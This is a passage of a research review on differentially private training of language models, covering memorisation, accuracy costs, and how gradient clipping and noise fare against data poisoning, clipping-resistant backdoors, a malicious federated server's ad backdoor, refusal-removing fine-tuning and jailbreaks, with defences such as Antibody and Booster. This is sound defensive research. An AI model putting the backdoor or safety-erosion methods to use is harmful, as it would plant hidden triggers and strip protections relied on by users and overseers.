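The canary test at ε = 0.1 fits the theory better. Exposure was about 1.44, the value expected from a random rank. However, Marek and colleagues contradict themselves about how well prefix-tuning resists extraction. They describe it as the most vulnerable method in their results section and the least vulnerable in their discussion.

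"Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection as Training for Adversarially Robust Language Models" recommends an ε below 0.1 for sensitive data. This is far stricter than common practice, and an anomaly in the paper's measurements at ε = 0.1 makes it hard to derive an exact threshold from them.

### Models with the same ε that memorise differently

Two privately trained models with the same ε can differ greatly in how much of their training data they memorize. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, demonstrated this by changing only the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate, and recalculating the noise each time to keep ε the same.

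The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models on about 33,000 company emails, and Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on profiles of invented authors. The secrets in the emails were details such as phone numbers. The researchers searched for the shortest prompt that made the model produce each secret, then divided the secret's length by the prompt's length. A higher ratio means the model itself stores more of the secret. For the invented authors, they asked the model directly which genre each one wrote in and checked the answer.

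The analysis included only models that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement on held-out text, so a low memorisation score couldn't just mean that training had failed. At ε = 8, some 7-billion-parameter models still gave the right genre for over 80% of the authors, while others did so for very few. Changing the random seed had a much smaller effect than changing the settings. The spread in memorisation between models grew with model size, dataset size and ε.

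The learning rate had the strongest influence on memorisation. For small GPT-2 models at ε = 4, doubling it raised the memorisation score about four times as much as doubling the batch size did. More training steps also increased memorisation.

The accounting formula helps explain this result. It omits the learning rate because it assumes that the attacker sees every noisy gradient. An attacker who sees only the finished model gets less information, and how much less depends on the training settings. With a learning rate of zero, for example, the finished model reveals nothing about the fine-tuning data, whatever ε the accountant calculates.

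Similarly, in Marek and colleagues' benchmark of Pythia models, LoRA at ε = 8 on German Wikipedia had an AUC of 59% in the main results and 77% in one run with other settings.

A company that tests a model at ε = 8 and finds little leakage can't assume that a model with ε = 4 and different settings is at least as safe. A standard based only on ε likewise can't ensure that a model with a lower ε is at least as safe.

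Auditing estimates a lower limit on ε by attacking the finished model. Hu and colleagues trained models on specially built canaries, estimated ε from the losses on them, and found that the estimates correlated only weakly with how much the models had memorised (−0.13). The estimates correlated much more strongly with the models' general quality (−0.71). A low estimate from this audit therefore did not show that secrets were safe, though a better audit might do more.

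### What private fine-tuning leaves exposed

The guarantee for private fine-tuning covers only the fine-tuning data, so extraction prompts can still recover text from pretraining. Marek and colleagues counted the pretraining samples that Pythia 1B could reproduce word for word after private fine-tuning. The number stayed above 460 with most methods and fell only to around 430 with prefix-tuning at ε = 0.1.

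Only some of the text that language models memorise is sensitive. In *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Das, Kolling and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to identify the sources of 5,000 strings that Pythia had memorised. GPT-4 attributed most of them to GitHub, with arXiv the next most common source. Many were number sequences, licence text or repeated code. When the researchers showed people 100 of the strings, fewer than 10% of participants marked them as sensitive. Counting memorised strings therefore exaggerates the privacy risk, although a single real password among them could still cause harm.

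Private fine-tuning also gives less protection to facts that appear in many records. The author profiles that Hu and colleagues used at ε = 8 included several paraphrases of the same information. The privacy guarantee applied only to single records, so at least some of the memorisation they found was of facts it did not cover.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* measures how often a fact must recur before a private model learns it. The researchers invented facts about the capitals of fictional places and trained a pretrained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. At ε = 13 and below, it learned none of them. (For ε = 1,311, the paper gives the threshold as 30 appearances per pass in one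 place and 7 in another.)

These thresholds are not safe limits for other models. Llama-2 learned authors' genres at ε = 8 from far fewer repetitions, probably because it is much larger and because Hu and colleagues tried many training settings.

Private fine-tuning does not protect text in the prompt. If the studio gives its assistant the email about the key as background for each conversation, the assistant can read it directly. A customer's question or a prompt injection could lead the assistant to reveal the email, even if the ε for fine-tuning is zero.

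Protecting such text requires adding noise when the model uses it. One approach gives different examples to several copies of the model and releases only a noisy summary of their answers. But every answer uses some of the privacy budget, and *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* describes maintaining a guarantee over many queries as an unsolved problem.

### The cost in accuracy and computing

Researchers often measure quality by perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about each next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. In the tests on GPT-2, private training raised perplexity with every method, and the increase was larger at smaller ε. Full fine-tuning and LoRA performed best. Prefix-tuning did so badly, especially with the larger model, that *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy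 Attacks?* advises against using it with DP-SGD.

Das and colleagues report much larger losses. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, an open model from Google, using DP-SGD with σ = 0.1 for 50 passes through a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Accuracy fell by about 70 percentage points on SciQ (school science questions), 10 on MMLU (many academic subjects), and 30 on HellaSwag (everyday reasoning).

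Those figures don't show a cost of privacy, because ordinary full fine-tuning on the same conversations did about the same damage. Accuracy fell by 75, 9 and 30 points without any privacy noise. With ordinary LoRA it fell by only 5, 3 and 3. The likeliest cause is therefore 50 passes of training on every parameter with a narrow set of conversations. (The small drop on MMLU doesn't mean that the model kept its academic knowledge. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%, and a model of this size doesn't start far above that.)

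The comparison did not include a run that combined LoRA with DP-SGD, but other experiments suggest that the combination would have done little harm. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff*, private LoRA training of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, had no significant effect on knowledge from pretraining. Marek and colleagues also found no noticeable loss of performance on unrelated datasets after private fine-tuning.

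The noise setting in the Gemma experiment is hard to interpret too. Das and colleagues' printed formula adds the noise after averaging the clipped gradients. Standard DP-SGD adds it before dividing by the batch size, so the noise in the printed version would be stronger by a factor equal to the batch size. Without knowing which version the software used, a reader can't compare σ = 0.1 with the same value elsewhere.

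Das and colleagues found that DP-SGD needed 1.33 times as many arithmetic operations as ordinary full fine-tuning, while ordinary LoRA needed 0.65 times as many. Memory can be a bigger obstacle because a simple implementation of DP-SGD stores a separate gradient for each example, which forces the developer to use smaller batches and slows training.

The extra time and memory that DP-SGD needs depend heavily on the implementation, and newer software avoids much of both. The experiments on GPT-2 used a technique called book-keeping, which saves intermediate results from the first backward pass and reuses them to calculate the clipped gradients. According to *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, this brings time and memory close to those of ordinary training.

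### Factual errors

Low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a model's text is factually correct. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* fine-tuned GPT-J with LoRA on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on artificial intelligence and 231 on other sciences that editors created after the model's pretraining ended. Each fine-tuned model was then given the title of an article and asked to write the text. Another language model split the output into separate claims and checked them against the original article.

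| Training | Correct claims, AI articles | Correct claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims on the AI articles by almost five points, while private training at ε = 8 produced no gain. The differences between private and ordinary training were statistically significant, except at ε = 16 on the AI articles. Yet on the science articles, the model trained at ε = 16 often had lower perplexity than the ordinarily fine-tuned model, so a developer who looked only at perplexity would have missed the loss in accuracy.

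Five computer science students checked a sample of 30 AI topics. In the texts that the automatic method had rated as more accurate, they judged that the source article supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. The students' judgements agreed only modestly with the automatic ones, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The researchers interpret the result as an increase in hallucination, where the models produce false statements instead of omitting what they failed to learn. The test encourages this because it requires a full article and offers no incentive to answer "I don't know". A test that accepted that answer could distinguish gaps in what a model learned from its tendency to make up facts.

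Some evidence about the mechanism comes from counting how many tokens were needed to cover 90% of the model's probability at each point in the text. The number was larger after private training, which means the model spread its probability over more tokens.

A toy model shows how noise can lead a language model to produce more false statements. The researchers combined 40 people, 25 foods and 25 places into 25,000 possible statements and labeled 2,000 of them true. A simple model learned from 200 examples by counting which word followed which. When the researchers added noise to the counts, the model gave some probability to word pairs that had never occurred together, and it produced more false statements. But noise on counts differs from noise on gradients, so the toy model only illustrates a possible cause.

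### VaultGemma

Google used differential privacy throughout the pretraining of VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters. The guarantee, with ε = 2, therefore covers the pretraining records, which private fine-tuning alone does not protect. It still does not cover facts that recur across many records or text in the prompt.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* compares VaultGemma with ordinary models on the same article-writing test. The last column uses a sample of older Wikipedia articles.

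| Model | Parameters | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 1 billion | 43.2% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 51.9% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 49.4% | 50.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 27.7% | 39.1% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma made significantly more errors than both ordinary Gemma models. On science articles it did no better than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, even though VaultGemma's training data probably included those articles and GPT-2 XL's could not have.

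The gap between VaultGemma and the two Gemma models only roughly measures the utility lost to privacy. Gemma 2 was trained on the same data mixture but has twice as many parameters, while Gemma 3 is the same size but was trained on different data. VaultGemma trailed both by 4.6 to 10.9 points, so size or data alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Private pretraining loses more utility than private fine-tuning, where the model keeps what it learned in ordinary pretraining. VaultGemma had to learn language and facts from gradients with noise added. In the experiment with fictional capitals, a GPT-2 trained from random parameters also needed more repetitions than the pretrained version to learn the same fact.

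### Clipping alone and noise alone

DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise to them, and most studies test only the combination. In *Is Privacy Noise Helpful Regularization or Harmful Optimization Noise*, a student course report from the University of Wisconsin, Tao tries to separate the two effects. Tao fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, to classify texts. The figures below are averages and standard deviations over five random seeds, using a quarter of the available training data.

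| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.6% ± 0.9 |
| Clipping only | 82.1% ± 0.8 |
| Noise only | 80.7% ± 1.5 |
| Clipping and noise, σ = 1 | 82.4% ± 0.9 |

With all the data, clipping alone lowered performance by 0.4 to 0.7 points for the three models in the report, while DP-SGD with σ = 2 (ε = 3.1) lowered it by 4.5 to 6.2 points. These results suggest that strong noise does more harm than clipping, at least with a clipping bound of 1. In Dadsetan and Rudzicz's earlier comparison, a small model also had lower loss with clipping alone than with both clipping and noise.

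With the smallest training set, accuracy was 78.4% under mild noise (σ = 0.5) and 77.2% under ordinary training. Noise can prevent a model from fitting a few examples too closely, so a benefit is plausible, but the difference is smaller than the variation between seeds.

The report is weak evidence. Tao doesn't name the dataset or give its size. The noise-only condition uses a clipping bound of one million so that clipping almost never happens, but DP-SGD scales the noise in proportion to that bound. Noise a million times stronger would have destroyed the model, so Tao must have scaled it in some other, unreported way. Tao also recommends repeating the experiments "with measured results", so the published numbers may not be measurements.

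Tao didn't test for leakage either. Clipping without noise provides no differential privacy guarantee, and its effect on extraction in large language models is still unknown.

### Leakage and accuracy side by side

The table lists the main results. AUCs are for membership inference, and a dash means the experiment in that row measured only accuracy.

| Source | Model and training | Task or data | ε | Leakage | Accuracy |
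|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* | GPT-2 XL, full fine-tuning | News articles | None; 10 | AUC 97.8%; about 58% | Perplexity rises as ε falls |
| Marek and colleagues | Pythia 1B, LoRA | German Wikipedia | 8 | AUC 77% | Perplexity 14.27 |
| Marek and colleagues | Pythia 1B, full fine-tuning | German Wikipedia | 8 | AUC 82% | Perplexity 14.60 |
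| Hu and colleagues | Llama-2 7B, LoRA | Invented authors | 8 | From very few to over 80% of secrets | At least 90% of the best model's gain |
| Das and colleagues | Gemma-2B, full fine-tuning | Customer-service chats | σ = 0.1 | Less recall of sensitive details than ordinary training | Down 70, 10 and 30 points on three benchmarks (75, 9 and 30 without privacy) |
| *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* | GPT-J 6B, LoRA | New AI articles | None; 16; 8 | – | 37.7%; 33.8%; 31.6% correct claims |
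| *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* | VaultGemma 1B, private pretraining | New AI articles | 2 | – | 43.2% correct claims (Gemma 3 1B: 51.9%) |
| Tao (student report) | Qwen2.5-7B | Text classification | None; 7.8; 3.1 | – | 84.7%; 82.9%; 78.6% |

The rows differ in attack, data and definition of success, so a lower AUC in one row doesn't mean that model is safer than the model in another. In the two Pythia rows, which are the closest to a fair comparison, LoRA leaked slightly less than full fine-tuning and had slightly better perplexity.

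### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to choose better training settings, and Hu and colleagues derived rules for doing so from their experiments. If two runs process the same total number of examples at the same learning rate, the one with larger batches and fewer steps should memorise less. If the product of batch size, steps and learning rate is the same, the run with the lower learning rate should memorise less. Models chosen by these rules leaked less than models chosen for the best accuracy. The usual advice to raise the batch size, learning rate and number of steps improves accuracy at a fixed ε, but it also increases memorisation.

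LoRA also helps, but it can't replace the noise. Das and colleagues argue that ordinary LoRA protects privacy about as well as DP-SGD and is more efficient. In their tests, models trained with LoRA were poor at recalling names and numbers from the training data, though this protection weakened with longer training and larger models. Other tests of LoRA without privacy noise contradict the claim. The secret code reached maximum exposure in GPT-2, which shows that a small number of trained parameters can hold a short secret. Marek and colleagues identified training texts with an average AUC of at least 93%.

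*DP-SelFT* (2026) reduces the effect of the noise by training only some of a model's layers. Choosing the layers on the private data would use up part of the privacy budget, so the method first creates a differentially private synthetic dataset. It briefly trains different sets of layers on the synthetic data, shifting their parameters in the most harmful direction by an amount that matches the expected noise. It then trains the set that performs best with these shifts on the private data. Because the selection uses only synthetic data, it adds nothing to ε beyond what creating that data adds.

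At ε = 5, this raised the average accuracy of OPT-350M, a small model from 2022, from 64.99% to 67.34% on four language tasks. The gain is modest, and the final accuracy is still low.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* tested an existing algorithm that distributes noise more adaptively and found that it did not reduce factual errors compared with standard DP-SGD.

*Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* is a paper on private preference training, which applies the same ideas to the data used to teach a model how to behave. Each record is usually one person's choice between two answers. In the direct approach, the developer trains the model to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, clips the gradient from each comparison, and adds noise to the sum of the clipped gradients.

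The other approach trains a reward model on the comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the developer trains the reward model privately and uses public prompts for reinforcement learning, the reinforcement learning needs no further noise because it is post-processing. Prompts from real users would need their own protection.

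This protects the people who made the comparisons, whose choices may reveal their health, politics or religion. It could also weaken safety training, because only a few comparisons may teach the model to refuse an unusual kind of request, and noise hides such rare patterns first. As with refusal demonstrations, a developer can leave out the noise for comparisons that aren't private.

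## Experiments with poisoned and harmful fine-tuning data

A poisoned example has to change a model's parameters before a trigger can work, and per-example clipping limits how far it can change them in one step. In experiments on small classifiers, this limit often stopped attackers who had one poisoned example but rarely those who had several. For language models, the closest evidence is about fine-tuning data that weakens safety training, and it is only indirectly relevant to clipping.

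### One poisoned example or several

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) trained small classifiers on pictures of clothing mixed with poisoned pictures. The poisoned pictures usually produced larger gradients than the clean ones, and these gradients pointed in a different direction. Because DP-SGD clips large gradients, the researchers tested it as a defence, even at settings that give no meaningful privacy.

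In the main experiment, the attacker wanted the model to misclassify one item, the target. The attacker slightly altered a correctly labelled example from another class so that the model represented it much like the target, and the victim then retrained an existing model on data that included this poison. For each target, the attacker tried up to 100 candidate poisons one at a time, and the attack counted as a success if any of them worked. In a stronger version, the attacker could add several poisons at once. The table shows the success rates and the share of the model's accuracy lost to the defence.

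| Attack | No defence | Clipping alone | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One poison, shopping records | 46.6% | 9.3% (cost under 10%) | 9.0% (cost under 10%) |
| One poison, CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 21.0% (cost 48%) | 21.2% (cost 15%) |
| Several poisons, shopping records | 100% | At least 94.7% (cost about 1%) | 7.1% (cost 75%) |

Clipping provided most of the protection against a single poison. The 9.3% result used C = 0.1 and no noise, while the 9.0% result used C = 4 and a noise multiplier of 0.01. That noise has a standard deviation of only 0.04 along any one direction, far too small to hide a clipped poison, which can contribute up to 4. On CIFAR-10, a run with a noise multiplier of 0.4 gave about the same protection as clipping alone and kept much more of the model's accuracy.

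Several poisons can get around clipping if their gradients point in the same direction. Five in one batch can move the summed gradient by up to 5C. As Hong and colleagues lowered C from 8 to 0.1, the average number of poisons needed rose from 1.1 to 5.4, but the attack still succeeded against nearly every target. Strong noise stopped the attack but also reduced the model's accuracy by three-quarters. A model that learns so little from its clean data would probably learn little from the poisons too.

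Developers of language models usually start from a model that someone else trained without DP-SGD. Hong and colleagues tested a similar case by using DP-SGD only for the retraining. One-poison attacks then succeeded 17.8% of the time, about twice as often as when the original training had also used DP-SGD. Attacks with several poisons succeeded 61.6% of the time.

Some attackers want to lower a model's accuracy on everything. When Hong and colleagues added mislabeled examples equal to 40% of the clean data, a linear classifier lost 2.8% of its accuracy without clipping and 1.1% with a clipping bound of C = 4. Adding noise made the loss larger again. Against a stronger attack, a clipping bound of 2 increased the accuracy loss from 17.8% to 21.7%. That attack used 4,320 poisoned examples, of which 3,970 were copies of one picture and the rest were copies of two others. It was strong because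 it repeated the same pictures, and clipping doesn't limit repetition. Such duplicates would be easy to find and remove, and Hong and colleagues call the attack unrealistic.

### Backdoors designed to survive clipping

These experiments used attacks that took no account of the defence. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, designed a poison for a model trained with clipping. Their aim was to measure privacy, so they report a lower bound on ε instead of an attack success rate. They trained 500 models on clean data and 500 on data with k poisons, then counted how often each group passed a test for the backdoor. If the probabilities are p₁ with the poisons and p₀ without them, the true ε is at least

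ln(p₁/p₀)/k.

A higher bound means each poison had a more detectable effect on the finished model. With 500 models in each group and 99% confidence, the test can return a value of at most 4.54.

An ordinary image backdoor consists of pictures with a small white square in one corner and the wrong label. For a classifier separating T-shirts from trousers, clipping without noise kept the bound for this backdoor at or below 0.11. A bound of 0.11 corresponds to each poison multiplying the probability of a positive test by about 1.12.

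The gradient for a linear classifier is the input x multiplied by a factor that grows with the classifier's error. A standard backdoor relies on a large error to produce a large gradient, and clipping removes that advantage. Jagielski and colleagues chose an input of ordinary size that points in the direction in which the clean examples vary least. Ordinary examples rarely move the parameters in that direction, so even a small change is detectable. On the clothing data, the new poison gave bounds that were on average 3.84 times as high as the standard backdoor's.

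The next table gives the bounds for the new poison on a small neural network. "Random start" means that each training run began from different random parameters, as is usual, and "fixed start" means that every run began from the same parameters.

| Training | C = 0.5 | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, random start | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Noise for ε = 1, random start | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
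| No noise, fixed start | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Noise for ε = 1, fixed start | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

With random starts, a low clipping bound reduced the poison's measured effect nearly as much as noise did. But with a fixed start, the effect reached the highest measurable value at every clipping bound until the researchers added noise. Clipping had only made the effect small enough to be hidden by the differences between random starts.

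Fine-tuning a published language model resembles the experiment's fixed start because the attacker can download the same starting parameters, although LoRA adds some random values of its own. The experiment therefore gives little reason to rely on clipping alone for fine-tuning. But it doesn't measure how often a trigger would work, since a test can detect a poison that is too weak to control the model's answers.

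### Noise, clipping and voting

In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) measured how often a backdoor trigger worked. They put a small patch, as the trigger, on half of the training images in one class of CIFAR-10 and relabelled those images as another class. They trained the final layers of a pretrained network on this data. Without a defence, the model classified 91.2% of clean images correctly, and the patch produced the attacker's label 98.1% of the time.

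More noise reduced both the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean images, by amounts that depended on the optimiser. The clipping bound C had an irregular effect. Razmi and colleagues varied C with the noise multiplier fixed at 5.6, so the noise grew in proportion to C and the experiment can't isolate the effect of clipping. With a small learning rate and a small C, the backdoor sometimes survived while the model learned the normal task less well. They suspect that the model learned the patch because it was striking and repeated, but failed to learn the more varied features of normal images. This explanation fits the earlier finding that gradient noise hides weak patterns first.

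When the attacker poisoned only 10% of the class, DP-SGD at ε = 2 kept the attack success rate at or below 1% with 88.7% accuracy. That is a good result for an accuracy loss of less than three points, but the undefended model's 98.1% attack success rate comes from the stronger attack and isn't a fair baseline. Group privacy can't explain the protection, because the guarantee for all 500 poisoned images together has an ε of 1,000, which is too weak to prevent the attack. Razmi and colleagues also used a standard patch, not one designed to survive clipping.

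The most effective defence in the study was a version of PATE, another method from privacy research, that used no noise. PATE divides the training data among many "teacher" models (200 in this case), has them vote on labels for a set of public images, and trains a "student" model on the results. Its privacy guarantee depends on adding noise to the votes, but Razmi and colleagues found that the version without noise resisted the backdoor best when they discarded every image on which too few teachers agreed. Each teacher had seen only a few poisoned images, so the teachers tended to disagree about images with the patch. Limiting the influence of each training example can therefore stop a backdoor without random noise, and methods other than clipping can do this.

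### When the server is the attacker

In federated learning, several organisations train copies of a model on their own data and send only the updates to a central server, which averages them. The server can clip each update to limit how much a malicious participant can contribute, but this protection depends on the server being honest.

*When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by the server. The server partly reconstructs the participants' training texts from their updates and uses those texts to create examples in which a certain phrase leads to an advertisement. After the last round of averaging, it fine-tunes the model on those examples. The backdoor worked nearly 100% of the time and had little effect on other answers. Clipping the participants' updates can't limit this final step, because the server performs it alone.

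If participants add noise, their texts might be harder to reconstruct, but this wouldn't necessarily stop the backdoor. In a preliminary test with Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions, Zhu, Dai and colleagues used made-up texts instead of reconstructed ones, and the trigger still worked 93% of the time. The quality of the model's answers to ordinary questions fell from 7.7 to 4.7 out of 10, so users would be more likely to notice that something was wrong.

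### Fine-tuning that removes refusals

Some companies let customers fine-tune a safety-trained model on data they upload. If the data includes examples of the model complying with harmful requests, the model may stop refusing such requests in general, without the trigger that a backdoor needs.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, measured how harmful fine-tuning data affects Llama-2-7B. They trained the model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, all or most of them school maths problems. Afterwards they asked it 699 malicious questions and used a moderation model to flag harmful responses. It flagged 2.1% of responses when all the examples were maths problems, 10.7% when 5% of the examples were harmful, and 23.9% when 20% were.

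Antibody is a defence that changes both the safety training and the later fine-tuning. During safety training, it looks for parameters at which a small step can't do much to make harmful answers more likely. The researchers measure this as

L_sharp(θ) = L_harm(θ) − min L_harm(φ),

where L_harm is the model's loss on a set of harmful answers and the minimum covers all parameters φ within a distance ρ of θ. A low value means that the harmful loss is nearly flat around θ, so harmful examples have short gradients. Training also keeps the harmful loss high by teaching the model to refuse. In addition, it simulates a harmful update and trains the model to refuse even after that update.

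During fine-tuning, Antibody gives each example a weight based on the model's existing safety training. It computes

r = log(probability of the example's answer / probability of a standard refusal)

and makes the weight proportional to e^r. In a batch with three maths problems at r = 2 and one harmful example at r = −1, each maths problem gets a weight of about 33% and the harmful example gets 1.6%. Equal weights would have given it 25%.

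Together, these steps reduced the share of harmful responses from 23.9% to 1.2% when 20% of the fine-tuning data were harmful. Accuracy on the maths problems was 15.1%, compared with 10.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The protection weakened at ten times the normal learning rate.

### Would clipping restrain harmful examples?

Nguyen, Le and colleagues also measured how large each example's gradient was just before fine-tuning. Harmful examples had larger gradients than benign ones after standard safety training, but smaller gradients after Antibody's safety training. The large gradients after standard training suggest that per-example clipping might help, but the experiments didn't include clipping.

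A rough calculation shows how much per-example clipping could reduce the influence of harmful examples. If a batch of 16 has three harmful examples with gradients of length 5 and 13 benign examples with gradients of length 1, the harmful examples account for 15 of the total length of 28, or 54%. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of C = 1 reduces the harmful share to 3 of 16, or 19%. Lowering C further doesn't reduce that share. Harmful examples whose gradients point in similar directions could also have more influence than 19% suggests, since the gradients of varied benign examples partly cancel out.

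The same calculation gives a different result for a model that has had Antibody's safety training. If the harmful gradients have length 0.2 and the benign ones length 1, the harmful share is 4%. Clipping all gradients to 0.2 would raise that share to 19%. A low clipping bound could therefore undo part of Antibody's benefit, especially if the developer raised the learning rate to make up for the shorter gradients.

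Results for Antibody's separate parts also suggest that clipping alone would not be enough. Flattening the harmful loss alone still left 13.0% of responses harmful. This step, applied during safety training, is meant to make harmful gradients shorter than benign ones at the start of fine-tuning, whereas clipping can at best make them equal in length. Flattening may differ from clipping in other ways, but the result shows that short gradients at the start don't prevent the damage.

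Clipping limits how much each harmful example can change the parameters at each pass, but small changes accumulate. In the standard experiment, the model goes through 200 harmful examples 20 times, so they contribute to the parameter updates 4,000 times, with or without clipping. Gradient lengths also change as the model learns. When Hong and colleagues retrained a small network on data that included pictures with a backdoor patch, the poisoned pictures had much longer gradients than the clean ones in the early passes, but relatively short gradients by the end. If harmful text examples behave the same way, clipping would restrain them mainly at the beginning of training.

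Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data contain nothing openly harmful. Some damaging examples may never have unusually large gradients, so a clipping bound set to catch outliers would not affect them. Antibody's example weights could miss them too, because a safety-trained model would not be expected to favor a refusal over a harmless answer.

A direct test would fine-tune copies of one safety-trained model on the same mixture of data: one without clipping, one with clipping, one with clipping and noise, and one at a lower learning rate. The test needs the last copy because clipping makes updates smaller, which alone can preserve refusals by making the model learn less from everything. The fairest comparison is between models that have learned the customer's task equally well.

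### Vaccine, Booster and other defences

Vaccine and Booster are earlier methods that change only the safety training. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) gives the steps for both.

Vaccine shifts the outputs of the model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text. If g is the gradient of the safety-training loss with respect to one of these outputs, the shift is ρg/‖g‖. The shift has a fixed length ρ and points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so it is a worst-case perturbation rather than random noise. Vaccine then trains the model to refuse despite the shift, so that later changes to its internal values are less likely to remove the refusals.

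Booster works on the parameters. It computes the gradient g_h of the loss on harmful answers, takes a short trial step that makes such answers more likely, and computes the gradient again as g̃_h. It then restores the parameters and updates them with

g_s + λ(g_h − g̃_h),

where g_s is the ordinary safety-training gradient and λ sets the strength of the defence. The added term makes the trial step less effective at lowering the harmful loss. Antibody's flattening uses almost the same term but adjusts λ at every step, adding only as much as it needs to reduce the sharpness by a chosen amount.

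Nguyen, Le and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-2-7B with four kinds of fine-tuning task. One of the methods was Lisa, which alternates between training on the customer's data and training on safety examples, and discourages large changes to the parameters. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

| Defence | Stage | Harmful responses | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.6% | 62.6% |
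| Vaccine | Safety training | 40.9% | 60.0% |
| Booster | Safety training | 19.0% | 65.2% |
| Lisa | Fine-tuning | 15.3% | 61.0% |
| Antibody | Both | 7.0% | 63.5% |

Vaccine did worse on average than no defence. Booster did well with small datasets, but its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.6% to 44.5% as the number of maths and harmful examples rose from 500 to 2,500, with the harmful share fixed at 20%. This is further evidence that a defence can wear off if it only weakens harmful gradients at the start.

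Antibody's own developers made this comparison, and Antibody did not do best in every case. On general instruction-following data, 24.2% of its responses were still harmful. Using Booster for safety training and Lisa for fine-tuning gave an average of 1.8% harmful responses on the other three tasks, close to Antibody's 1.3%. On Gemma-2-9B, a larger model, this combination did better than Antibody, with 2.7% against 4.7%.

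Akram and colleagues combined Vaccine and Booster in one training procedure. The combination's outputs had the lowest harmfulness score from an automatic moderation tool, while Booster alone kept the highest refusal rate, 50% (five of ten prompts). Because they used only ten test prompts and one training run per setting, they present the trade-off as a pattern to investigate, not an established effect.

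Vaccine, Booster and Antibody all use harmful requests or answers to determine their changes, whereas DP-SGD treats harmful and benign examples alike. The success of those three methods is therefore not evidence that clipping or random noise would work.

### Jailbreaks of an unpoisoned model

The harmful fine-tuning tests measure whether a model still refuses malicious requests after someone has tampered with its training data. The test prompts are malicious questions, not prompts carefully worded to get round a refusal. If the quizmaster prompt worked on the puzzle assistant before fine-tuning, it would still work even if a defence blocked every harmful example in the fine-tuning data.

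A backdoor trigger is an exception, because blocking the effect of the poisoned data also disables the trigger. Methods such as Vaccine might help against other prompts too, since a jailbreak also changes a model's activations. Testing this would require jailbreak prompts and a model trained on clean data.

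## Jailbreak tests of language models trained with random noise

The most direct test of whether gradient noise protects against jailbreaks is to fine-tune a safety-trained model on harmless data, once with DP-SGD and once without, and then attack both copies. No published study appears to have done this for jailbreaks or prompt injections, though one may exist in an appendix or a small workshop paper. The claim that DP-SGD helps against such prompts therefore has no known experimental support.

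Li, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-PBE*, built a privacy-testing toolkit that can both train a model with DP-SGD and test a model against jailbreaks. The jailbreaks come from 15 hand-written templates or from another language model that writes and revises them. But the researchers present DP-SGD as protection for fine-tuning data, and they measure leakage of that data with extraction and membership inference. Their main finding about differential privacy, that it looks promising for securing such data, is not about jailbreaks.

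On Llama-2 7B, DP-SGD took 1.2 times as long per example as ordinary training and used about the same memory, so compute is not an obstacle to these tests. But they would need a different jailbreak measure from the toolkit's, which counts every response that isn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak.

The experiment should also test the original model. Suppose a set of jailbreaks works 10% of the time on the original, 30% after ordinary fine-tuning and 15% after fine-tuning with DP-SGD. DP-SGD would then have halved the attack success rate compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but only by keeping the model closer to the original, which a lower learning rate might also have done.

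Without that experiment, the nearest evidence comes from models with random noise in their embeddings, activations or parameters.

### Noise on embeddings

*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) adds noise to the embeddings of every training text during fine-tuning. For a text of L tokens with d numbers per token, the method draws Ld numbers uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiplies them by α/√(Ld), where α sets the strength. With α = 5, L = 100 and d = 4,096, the multiplier is 5/640, so each embedding value changes by at most about 0.008. The noise vector for the whole text has a Euclidean length of about α/√3, or 2.9 for α = 5, however many tokens the text has.

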